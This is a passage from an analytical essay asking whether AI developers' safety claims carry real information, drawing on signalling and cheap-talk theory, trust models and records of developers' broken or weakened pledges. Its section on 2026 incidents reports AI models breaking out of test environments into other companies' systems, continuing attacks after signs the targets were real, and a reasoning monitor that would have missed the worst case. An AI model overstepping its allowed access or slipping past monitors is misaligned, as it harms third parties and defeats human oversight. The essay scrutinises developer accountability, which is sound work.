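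AlgoSoc was right that government backing is valuable to a company, and Murray Edelman's theory fits AI best on this point. But AlgoSoc's dismissal of scenarios in which AI escapes human control has held up poorly, because AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems in 2026. AlgoSoc also understated the summit's importance. Britain used the occasion to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body that went on to test developers' models, although the communiqué itself was not binding.

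The pledges made at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, were just as mixed. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework, but the second promise depended on thresholds that each company would set for itself.

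### Telling symbol from substance

Two questions help distinguish acts that only reassure people from acts that may change the risk: does the act force anyone to do something they would rather not do, and could an outsider notice if the organisation quietly abandoned it? The table applies both questions to a tobacco promise and some common AI promises.

| Act | Whom does it constrain? | Could an outsider notice if it lapsed? |
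|---|---|---|
| The tobacco industry's pledge of honest research | Nobody, since the companies controlled the money | Only after courts opened the files |
| A summit declaration that AI should be safe | Nobody | No, because it requires nothing in particular |
| A promise to publish a safety framework by a set date | The developer, mildly | Yes, the document would be missing |
| A promise to stop if a model crosses the developer's own threshold | The developer, unless it redraws the threshold | Only if it publishes its test results and every change to the threshold |
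| A safety committee that can delay a release | Managers who want to launch | Rarely, since outsiders don't see what the committee discusses |
| Keeping a finished model off the market | The developer, which gives up sales | Yes, customers would be able to buy it |

OpenAI said in 2024 that its safety committee had the formal power to delay a launch. If the committee never uses that power, the public can't tell whether every model was ready or the members always gave way. A published record of its decisions, including those management opposed, would help the public tell which.

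An act that fails the test may still lower the risk. For example, a developer's engineers might follow a strict unpublished rule about monitoring their models, even though no outsider would notice if they dropped it. But such an act can't give the public a reason to feel safer. Passing the test doesn't reveal a company's motives, as the dispute over Claude Mythos showed. A constraint may also be real but trivial, such as a duty to publish a document with little in it.

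### Objections

Companies are sometimes held to promises they made to reassure the public. Lawyers cited the "Frank Statement" in Florida's 1995 lawsuit against the tobacco industry, and it became a trial exhibit in Minnesota. The same may be happening with AI safety frameworks. Developers wrote them voluntarily, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Lauren Edelman's work suggests a less encouraging reading, in which the companies wrote the standard that the state then applied to them. Both readings seem to me to fit the law's wording, and which matters more will depend on whether anyone enforces it.

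Many of the people who write pledges and sit on committees are sincere. That is consistent with the theory, since Murray Edelman expected sincerity, though it counts against using "safetywashing" to mean lying. Meyer and Rowan went further, calling the confidence such displays create "in no way fraudulent". Staff who publicly commit to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to carry it out. A safety team set up for show could gain influence this way, particularly if its members took the job because they believed in it.

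Symbols can also inform people. *From the Folk Theory to Symbolic Politics* (Mendelberg, 2018) gives the example of shark attacks off New Jersey during Woodrow Wilson's presidency. Wilson held a cabinet meeting, while the state's governor offered bounties and sent out a fleet of boats. Neither could stop the sharks, but voters could reasonably infer which man cared more about their problem. By the same reasoning, a developer's gesture may reveal something about its priorities even if the gesture does nothing for safety. Mendelberg says that how often symbols mislead people is an important question but difficult to study.

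The most serious complaint about Murray Edelman's theory is that it can explain anything. If the public is calm, the symbols worked, and if it is angry, other symbols aroused it. In *The Construction of Social Problems as Buttresses of Inequalities* (1987), Edelman wrote that explanations of social problems are not "a set of falsifiable propositions", and a critic could say the same of his theory. Fenster values Edelman's work but thinks he never worked out how to study what he described (*On Idiocratic Theory*, 2007).

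In 2010 Kling predicted that American banks would extract money more efficiently with Elizabeth Warren at a new consumer protection agency, because she would reassure the public. A reader asked why the banks were fighting her if she was only a symbol. Another replied that they might only be pretending to. With that reply, the banks' behaviour can no longer count against the theory, because both support and opposition would fit it. The agency later ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion, more than half of it to customers, which suggests that it did more than reassure the public.

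The theory is testable if its users state their predictions in advance. For an AI summit, they would have to predict that worry falls among people who hear about it, that it falls most for risks nobody can observe, and that developers then face lighter rules than they otherwise would. Surveys before and after the summit could test the first two predictions. Testing the third requires a comparison with similar places where no such gesture took place, which Edelman also lacked for electricity prices.

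## When does a claim that nobody can check carry information?

A claim carries information if developers are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. If every developer calls its models safe whether or not they are, a listener learns nothing from the claim. Real claims usually provide some evidence but not proof. Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much a particular claim should change a listener's belief.

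### How far should the word "safe" move a listener?

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Developers with adequate safeguards say "safe" 98% of the time. Developers with inadequate ones say it 90% of the time, because some are mistaken and others have a product to sell. After hearing "safe", the listener should put the chance that the safeguards are adequate at

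(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%.

So the claim is worth about two percentage points. Now suppose the listener instead sees the result of an honest test, which 90% of the adequate developers pass and 30% of the inadequate ones. A pass raises the figure to

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 75%.

Passing the test is much better evidence that a developer is adequate than saying "safe", because inadequate developers often fail the test. This is true even though adequate developers say "safe" more often than they pass. Making the test easier for adequate developers would hardly help. If all of them passed, confidence that a developer who passes is adequate would rise to 77%. It would rise to 90% if only 10% of inadequate developers passed.

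Developers also have to report test results honestly. If they can take the test five times and publish only a pass, about 83% of the inadequate developers will pass at least once (assuming the attempts are independent), and a published pass should raise a reader's belief that the developer is adequate to only about 55%.

Nobody knows the true percentages for AI developers, but economists have worked out what determines whether good and bad sellers behave alike.

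### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

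In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. Buyers would lose money on average at any price, so no cars are sold.

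A careful AI developer may not be able to charge more for its care. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge sellers by the group's average quality, the rewards for good quality go mostly to the group. A developer that prevents a disaster protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own, but it alone pays for the precautions.

Akerlof's model of the used-car market assumes that sellers know the quality of what they are selling, but AI developers don't always know. For almost a year, Anthropic didn't know that its filters were off on its contractors' platforms. If buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, Akerlof's market recovers, and cars sell at a price that reflects their expected quality. That would help trade without making the product any safer. AI customers also buy mainly for usefulness, which they can judge, so the AI market has no reason to collapse like the one for used cars.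 It is more likely that developers will spend less on safety.

Akerlof listed some institutions that help when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A traveller trusts a chain restaurant on the motorway because the chain would lose customers if its hamburgers were bad. This works because customers can judge the hamburgers by eating them. A brand is a much weaker guarantee against a catastrophe that may happen once or never.

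### Costly signals

Sellers of good products want to set themselves apart. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how able job applicants could do this when anyone can claim to be able. He answered that they can do something that less able applicants would not find worthwhile.

In Spence's example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart. An amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y*, in money and effort, and a more able worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers won't study if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and more able workers will if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is 1.5, a less able worker nets 0.5 by studying and a more able worker nets 1.25, while either gets 1 by not studying.

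The employer can now tell the workers apart, even if the education taught them nothing. This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A costly signal therefore has to cost the untrustworthy party more. A lavish conference on AI safety doesn't meet this condition, because a careless developer could pay for the same conference at the same price.

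Spence assumed that employers eventually find out how productive their workers are, and so correct any mistaken beliefs about what a degree means. But a decade without a catastrophe won't show the public that it was wrong about what a large safety team means.

He also assumes that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, which is why they need costly signals. More encouragingly, this assumption doesn't hold for AI developers. They release models repeatedly, so they have a reputation to protect, but false claims damage it only if someone discovers them.

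### Cheap talk

Most safety claims are closer to cheap talk, statements that are as easy for the speaker to make when they are false as when they are true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says, in a way that affects them both. In the model, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

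Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The public wants a level of precaution equal to the risk, while the developer always wants 0.1 less. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual level of precaution and the level it wants. If the public believed exact figures, the developer would understate the risk, so the public can't take exact figures at face value.

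A vaguer message can still carry information. The developer says "low" if the risk is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. The public responds with precautions at the middle of the stated range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The message is honest, but a risk of 0.69 gets the same label as a risk of 0.01. If the developer wanted 0.25 less precaution than the public, even this message would carry no information.

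Sobel and Crawford also showed that talk can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but talk carries no information if their interests are directly opposed. AI developers are somewhere in between. Their staff want to avoid dying in a pandemic as much as the public does, so their claims about catastrophic risk can carry some information. They have more reason to differ from the public over delays and regulation.

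This model assumes that the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own, but people disagree about how far AI developers' interests differ from the public's. Someone who thinks a developer's warnings are advertising should draw different conclusions from them than someone who thinks they are sincere. The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth and can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places lying without penalty at one end of a continuum and, at the other, markets where sellers can withhold information but can't lie. AI developers are again in between, since a false claim may bring embarrassment or a lawsuit.

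### When silence gives the answer away

In theory, claims at the other end of that continuum, which can be checked later, carry far more information. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the number.

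*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is bad, so he discloses everything. By this reasoning, a developer that publishes no results on biological weapons must have alarming ones.

The result depends on claims that someone can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. Anthropic's claim to have some of the industry's strongest safeguards is hard to verify for the same reason, because it isn't clear what "strongest" means.

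Milgrom also assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. Suppose that 40% of developers never ran a certain test, 30% passed it and 30% failed it, and that only those that passed publish. About 43% of the silent developers (30 in every 70) failed, compared with 30% of all developers. Silence is therefore still a bad sign, but outsiders can't tell which silent developers failed the test and which never ran it. A developer can also avoid getting a bad result by not running the test.

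Finally, buyers have to be able to process all the information. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has more data than the buyer can absorb, and he reports only the most favourable items. A sensible buyer allows for this but still doesn't learn what the salesman left out. A developer that publishes a long system card with a short announcement can similarly put only the most favourable results in the announcement, even if every number in both is correct.

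Some evidence also suggests that silence doesn't always mean bad news. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research by Bederson and colleagues in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them, while others with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from those with lower ones. A developer that people already trust might likewise keep quiet, but unlike these restaurants, it would have no inspector's rating to show if anyone asked.

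### Why people stop checking

These theories assume that the public either can check a claim or can't. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people can check but that doing so lowers their payoff, and it defines trust as checking less often. In its model, users and developers meet over several rounds, and members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing best. Each developer is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round. Some users always use the AI without checking, some never use it, and some check every round and stop using it if it was unsafe. Two other types check less often after several safe rounds, or several unsafe ones, in a row.

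Suppose a developer earns 4 in each round in which someone uses its product, safety costs it 1, the penalty for being unsafe is 0.5, and there are 10 rounds. A user gains 4 from safe AI, loses 0.8 from unsafe AI, and pays 0.5 for each check. The table shows average payoffs per round under the paper's formulas. (The paper's own simulations use a safety cost of 0.5.)

| What the user does | User, with a safe developer | Safe developer | User, with an unsafe developer | Unsafe developer |
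|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses, never checks | 4 | 3 | −0.8 | 3.5 |
| Always checks, leaves if unsafe | 3.5 | 3 | −0.58 | 0.35 |
| Never uses | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If users always check, an unsafe developer has a customer in only one round out of ten and averages 0.35, while a safe one earns 3. Developers therefore become safe. But a user facing a safe developer gets 3.5 by checking and 4 by not checking, so users stop checking. An unsafe developer then earns 3.5 while a safe one still earns 3, which gives developers a reason to be unsafe.

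With these numbers, developers do better by being safe as long as about 16% of users keep checking, even if the rest use the AI without checking. But each user would rather leave the checking to somebody else.

A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes this problem. If the penalty is 1.5, an unsafe developer earns 2.5 even when nobody checks, which is less than the 3 it would earn by being safe. The developer's revenue doesn't matter, because it is 4 either way.

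Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can last:

- Nobody uses AI and developers are unsafe. This can last if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Everyone uses unsafe AI. This can last if users still gain from it and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses safe AI. This can last if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

A large penalty makes the last outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If nobody is using AI, a developer that pays for safety loses 1 per round, so a market that starts without users can stay that way. Widespread use of unsafe AI seems the most relevant danger for today's chatbots. A model with broken safeguards against biological weapons can still be very useful to its customers, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

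In the simulations, developers' behavior depended heavily on the cost of checking. In one set, developers quickly became safe when checks cost little, even though the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.5, developers kept switching between safe and unsafe, and when it cost 1, they became unsafe and users left. Safety held up better in simulations where users and developers learned by trial and error, because a few users kept experimenting with checks.

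As Bashir and colleagues acknowledge, the model leaves out information asymmetry. This is a serious omission for safety claims, because a user in the model can pay for a check and see the truth, while no ordinary user can pay to inspect a developer's internal logs. The model also penalises unsafe developers whether or not anyone checks. In reality someone has to catch them, and if that happened one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10 to outweigh a safety cost of 1. Developers in the model also never change their behaviour partway through, so none can behave well until users relax and then start cutting corners.

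The model contains no data about people, so it can't show how real users respond to audits or how large actual legal penalties are. It is most useful for its explanation of why checking tends to decay, which doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

### If a regulator does the checking

Most people would prefer to have someone check for them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, models regulators who can either enforce the rules or save the expense. In the basic version, regulators earn money when people use AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, so they always do better by not enforcing them. Harsher penalties for developers don't help, because regulators don't impose them.

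Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and unsafe developers return. In the other, users trust AI only if the regulator has a good record. This worked well when enforcement cost the regulator 0.5 and the regulator gained 4 from public use of AI. It wasn't enough when enforcement cost 5, which was more than the regulator stood to gain.

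The second remedy assumes that the public knows which regulators do their job. For AI, this raises the original problem again, since someone who can't judge a developer's tests may not be able to judge a regulator's either. The remedy might still be an improvement, because a few regulators are easier to watch than hundreds of models.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play users, developers and regulators. The models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the earlier theory predicted. Making trust depend on the regulator's record encouraged safe development in some of the GPT-4o games but led to low trust with Mistral Large. Because the results differed between the two models, they are weak evidence about how people would behave.

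### Which acts by developers are costly signals?

A delayed release costs a careful developer and a careless one roughly the same sales, so the delay alone does little to show which developer is careful. It might even cost the careless one less if its product wasn't ready. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding Claude Mythos Preview but gained a lot of publicity, so outsiders can't easily work out what the decision cost. They learn more from a delay if the developer promises not to release the model until it passes an outside test. A careful developer then expects to lose a few weeks, while a careless one risks never being able to release the model.

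Publishing unfavourable results does more harm to a developer that has more of them, so it meets Spence's condition if the developer commits in advance to publishing whatever it finds. Without that commitment, the developer can pick a harmless failure to publish and look candid. Anthropic's admission about its contractor filters was more than a show of candour, because it undermined the company's own published rating. The admission probably gives readers reason to trust Anthropic's word a little more, but also to trust its safeguards a little less.

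Accepting liability is the closest parallel to education in Spence's model, because the promise costs a safer developer less. Suppose a developer agrees to pay for any disaster its model causes, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The promise costs the developer an average of $10 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is one in a thousand, and $100 million if it is one in a hundred. Grossman similarly proposed that when nobody can verify a product's quality, the seller can guarantee it against a breakdown that everyone can see.

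But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas the chance of an AI disaster also depends on who attacks the model. A promise to pay for harm also works only if victims can trace the harm to a particular model and the developer has enough money to pay. If each developer had only $1 billion, the promise would cost a careful one $1 million a year and a careless one $10 million, which the careless one might be willing to pay to look safe. An overconfident developer would also accept liability, so the promise shows what a company believes about its model, which may be wrong.

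Giving outside reviewers the right to publish is a good signal if the developer gives up its veto before they start work, because only a developer that expects a fairly good review can do this at little risk. Anthropic didn't use its veto over METR's review of the August report, but when a company keeps a veto, readers can't tell how many reviews it has blocked. A developer also risks very little if it lets reviewers publish anything but shows them only its public system card.

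## Have developers' claims held up when someone checked?

Academics, campaigners and journalists have compared some developers' claims with what the companies later did. Other claims were tested by accident in 2026, when models broke into real companies' systems. Most of the checkers had only public evidence, so they could judge promises and published reasoning better than they could judge the models' safety.

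### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the files a thief could use to run a trained model. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

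Researchers divided the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%.

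Losing a point doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Ten or eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for weight security, but a company that protected its weights well and published nothing about it would also score zero. (The paper's text and table are inconsistent about Palantir, which is why the average appears as 17% in one place and 23% in another.) Companies also have a fair reason not to publish details of their security, since those details could help thieves.

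Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material.

Several companies had already announced they were keeping their commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of them. Meta said it had met its promise to share information about risks by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted this only as public reporting, since the promise concerned sharing with governments and other companies. It's hard to say who was right, because the White House never defined compliance or assigned anyone to monitor it. The researchers had no obvious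 stake in any company's score, but they favour more disclosure, and their method gives companies higher scores for it.

The 2024 Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Twenty companies eventually signed it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had still not published a framework by November 2025, months after the deadline. Three of the eight were Chinese, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), which still had no published framework in mid-2026.

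### Anthropic's changing safety policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter precautions for more dangerous models. The company promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

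In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist pointed out that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 in the way it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did say which abilities would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those abilities, and that these were missing. The reporter disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic, which if anything would bias the reporting in the company's favor.

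Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, which requires the board's approval, and it made the change seven months before the release. But it had not done what it had promised in 2023. Anthropic also didn't note the promise's removal in its main list of past versions, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF linked from the same page to find it.

Early in 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change. Earlier versions barred it from releasing a model whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. Version 3.0 replaces most of the tiered safety levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that the risks are under control, and Anthropic itself decides whether the argument is strong. It now commits to holding back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less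 safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He noted that it no longer has thresholds for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. It adds some duties, including a risk report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what its rivals are doing.

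Revising a safety policy doesn't always mean breaking it. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew which tests would be useful, and a company that ignored what it had learned since would be less safe. Even Mowshowitz accepts, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that developers would never write strict rules if they could never loosen them, but he wants the bar for changing rules to be much higher when a release is pending.

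It also matters whether the reason for a change was foreseeable. The October 2024 revision looks fairly innocent, since Anthropic could say it had found a better way to organise its precautions. Version 3.0 is harder to defend, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop at a danger line was valuable mainly because it would hold under competition. The argument against pausing while competitors continue may still be correct. But some people, as Mowshowitz points out, relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and they can't revise those decisions so easily.

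### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

Other companies besides Anthropic also retreated. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives the results overall and for three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
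|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

No company scored above D+ on "existential safety", which covers preparations for keeping control of far more capable AI. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. It also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release if executives wanted to go ahead.

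The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers are well known for the same concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the panel disagreed. The three companies that failed did not answer the institute's survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and so let customers add their own safety controls.

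These objections apply to the grades more than to the finding about pledges, since anyone can compare an old policy with its replacement. Someone who followed only the grades would not have noticed that Anthropic gave up its best-known promise. The company scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, after it had dropped the promise. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the institute changed its indicators between editions.

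### Do the test results support the conclusions?

In 2025 a critic who runs two websites about AI companies' safety practices reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The critic had no inside access and checked only whether the published evidence supported the published conclusions.

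OpenAI's report on its model o3 is a good example. OpenAI said several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them in its "high" risk category. So o3 was not there yet. An argument for that conclusion would need roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI gave o3 tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.
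2. A model able to help a novice in a meaningful way would score above some level.
3. o3 scored below that level.
4. Therefore o3 could not yet give such help.

OpenAI described its tests of o3 and reported the scores, but never stated what score would show that the model could help a beginner. Of the four tests, o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the other three, it equalled or clearly beat human experts. If matching experts was enough, OpenAI was wrong to conclude that o3 couldn't help a beginner. If a higher score was needed, OpenAI had to explain why a model that troubleshoots experiments as well as an expert couldn't give that help.

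OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as that written tests don't measure whether a novice can carry out the steps in a laboratory. But if that was the reason, only low scores would be reassuring, and o3's were high. Readers could not tell from the report what OpenAI's reason was or what result would have changed its mind.

The critic also complained that developers underestimate their models by testing them badly. A model may fail because it lacks a tool or gives up too early, and a determined user can fix such problems. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. On part of another research test, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 from the previous version. When outside researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests, success on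 one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

The critic acknowledged cherry-picking these examples, because companies reveal too little for a systematic comparison. The critic also accepted that Google DeepMind's scores on cyberattacks were low enough to fit the company's conclusion. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta had reached a true conclusion from tests that didn't support it, and the same could easily be true of OpenAI's o3.

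Researchers who want better reporting have found similar gaps. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers may say a model is "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require more evidence from any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities. The rule would apply whatever the result, so that authors couldn't avoid it by wording their findings modestly.

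Anthropic partly answered the critic in its August 2026 risk report, which set out the case about misaligned models as a series of numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do much harm while hiding it from people who monitor their reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that several later claims fail if this one does. The argument implies that the risk is "very low", but Anthropic rated it "low" because the argument might be mistaken.

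Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be useful and now thinks he was wrong. He accepts the first claim for now but objects that another rests on little more than the company's experience. He also doesn't believe that the report's eight routes to catastrophe cover everything that could go wrong. Critics can now say which step of the argument they reject, whereas with o3 they could only say that the middle of the argument was missing.

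It is still often unclear what result would change a company's mind. In July, the Future of Life Institute told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and told Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. METR had also found inadequate support for one of the ratings in Anthropic's February report.

### What the 2026 break-ins revealed

Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* says that Hugging Face reported the July 2026 break-in to its system five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests should have run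 in sealed simulations, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The incidents undermined an assurance about containment. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests to see what a model can do, which Anthropic says is safe only if the test is properly contained. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its monitoring work had missed tests run with outside partners. Mowshowitz thinks this also weakens the August risk report, which relies partly on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave. His statement that the models had open internet access 141,006 times without anyone noticing overstates Anthropic's figure, which counts the test runs in which a model could have obtained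 access.

Anthropic had also published reassuring information about its models' character. Its system cards described mild forms of reckless behaviour, but the company now says its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents didn't hold up either. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. It found some reassurance in its newest model, which had stopped on realising that its target was real. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and altered the evidence in front of them. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the signs that its surroundings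 were real became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

One part of the July account has held up better. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, and its tests found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three original incidents. However, a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and METR is investigating independently.

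Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after journalists had found them. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and promised a full account once it had the facts. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that The Information had the story first. On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google said that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Both companies' tests, like Anthropic's, had used environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July, so Google apparently waited several weeks to disclose the incident (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

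Developers also often make the vaguer claim that they keep the public safe by testing models before release. In these two cases, the tests themselves created danger. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It meant that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage. But Gemini was already inside another company's systems by then, and Anthropic's reruns suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time.

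### Which claims hold up best

Companies' claims to have published something hold up fairly well, especially when publishing also helps sell the product. In the White House study, all 16 companies had described what their models could do, but only five had reported safety evaluation results, and only two had shown that their trust and safety teams had the resources or authority to act. Specific technical claims, such as which attacks a filter would block, can also hold up when tested later.

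Promises to give up something valuable in future have held up much worse, as the four weakened pause pledges show, and so have claims that a problem doesn't exist. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a fourth, which the company found only while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which gives it a much stronger basis for saying there were no others like it.

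Counting failed claims would be a poor way to rank developers. Anthropic's failures take up much of this history partly because it published the policies, reports and corrections that exposed them. It also ranked first in the July index. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments and has published no safety framework, so it has made very few safety promises that could fail.

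## Does the public believe what developers say?

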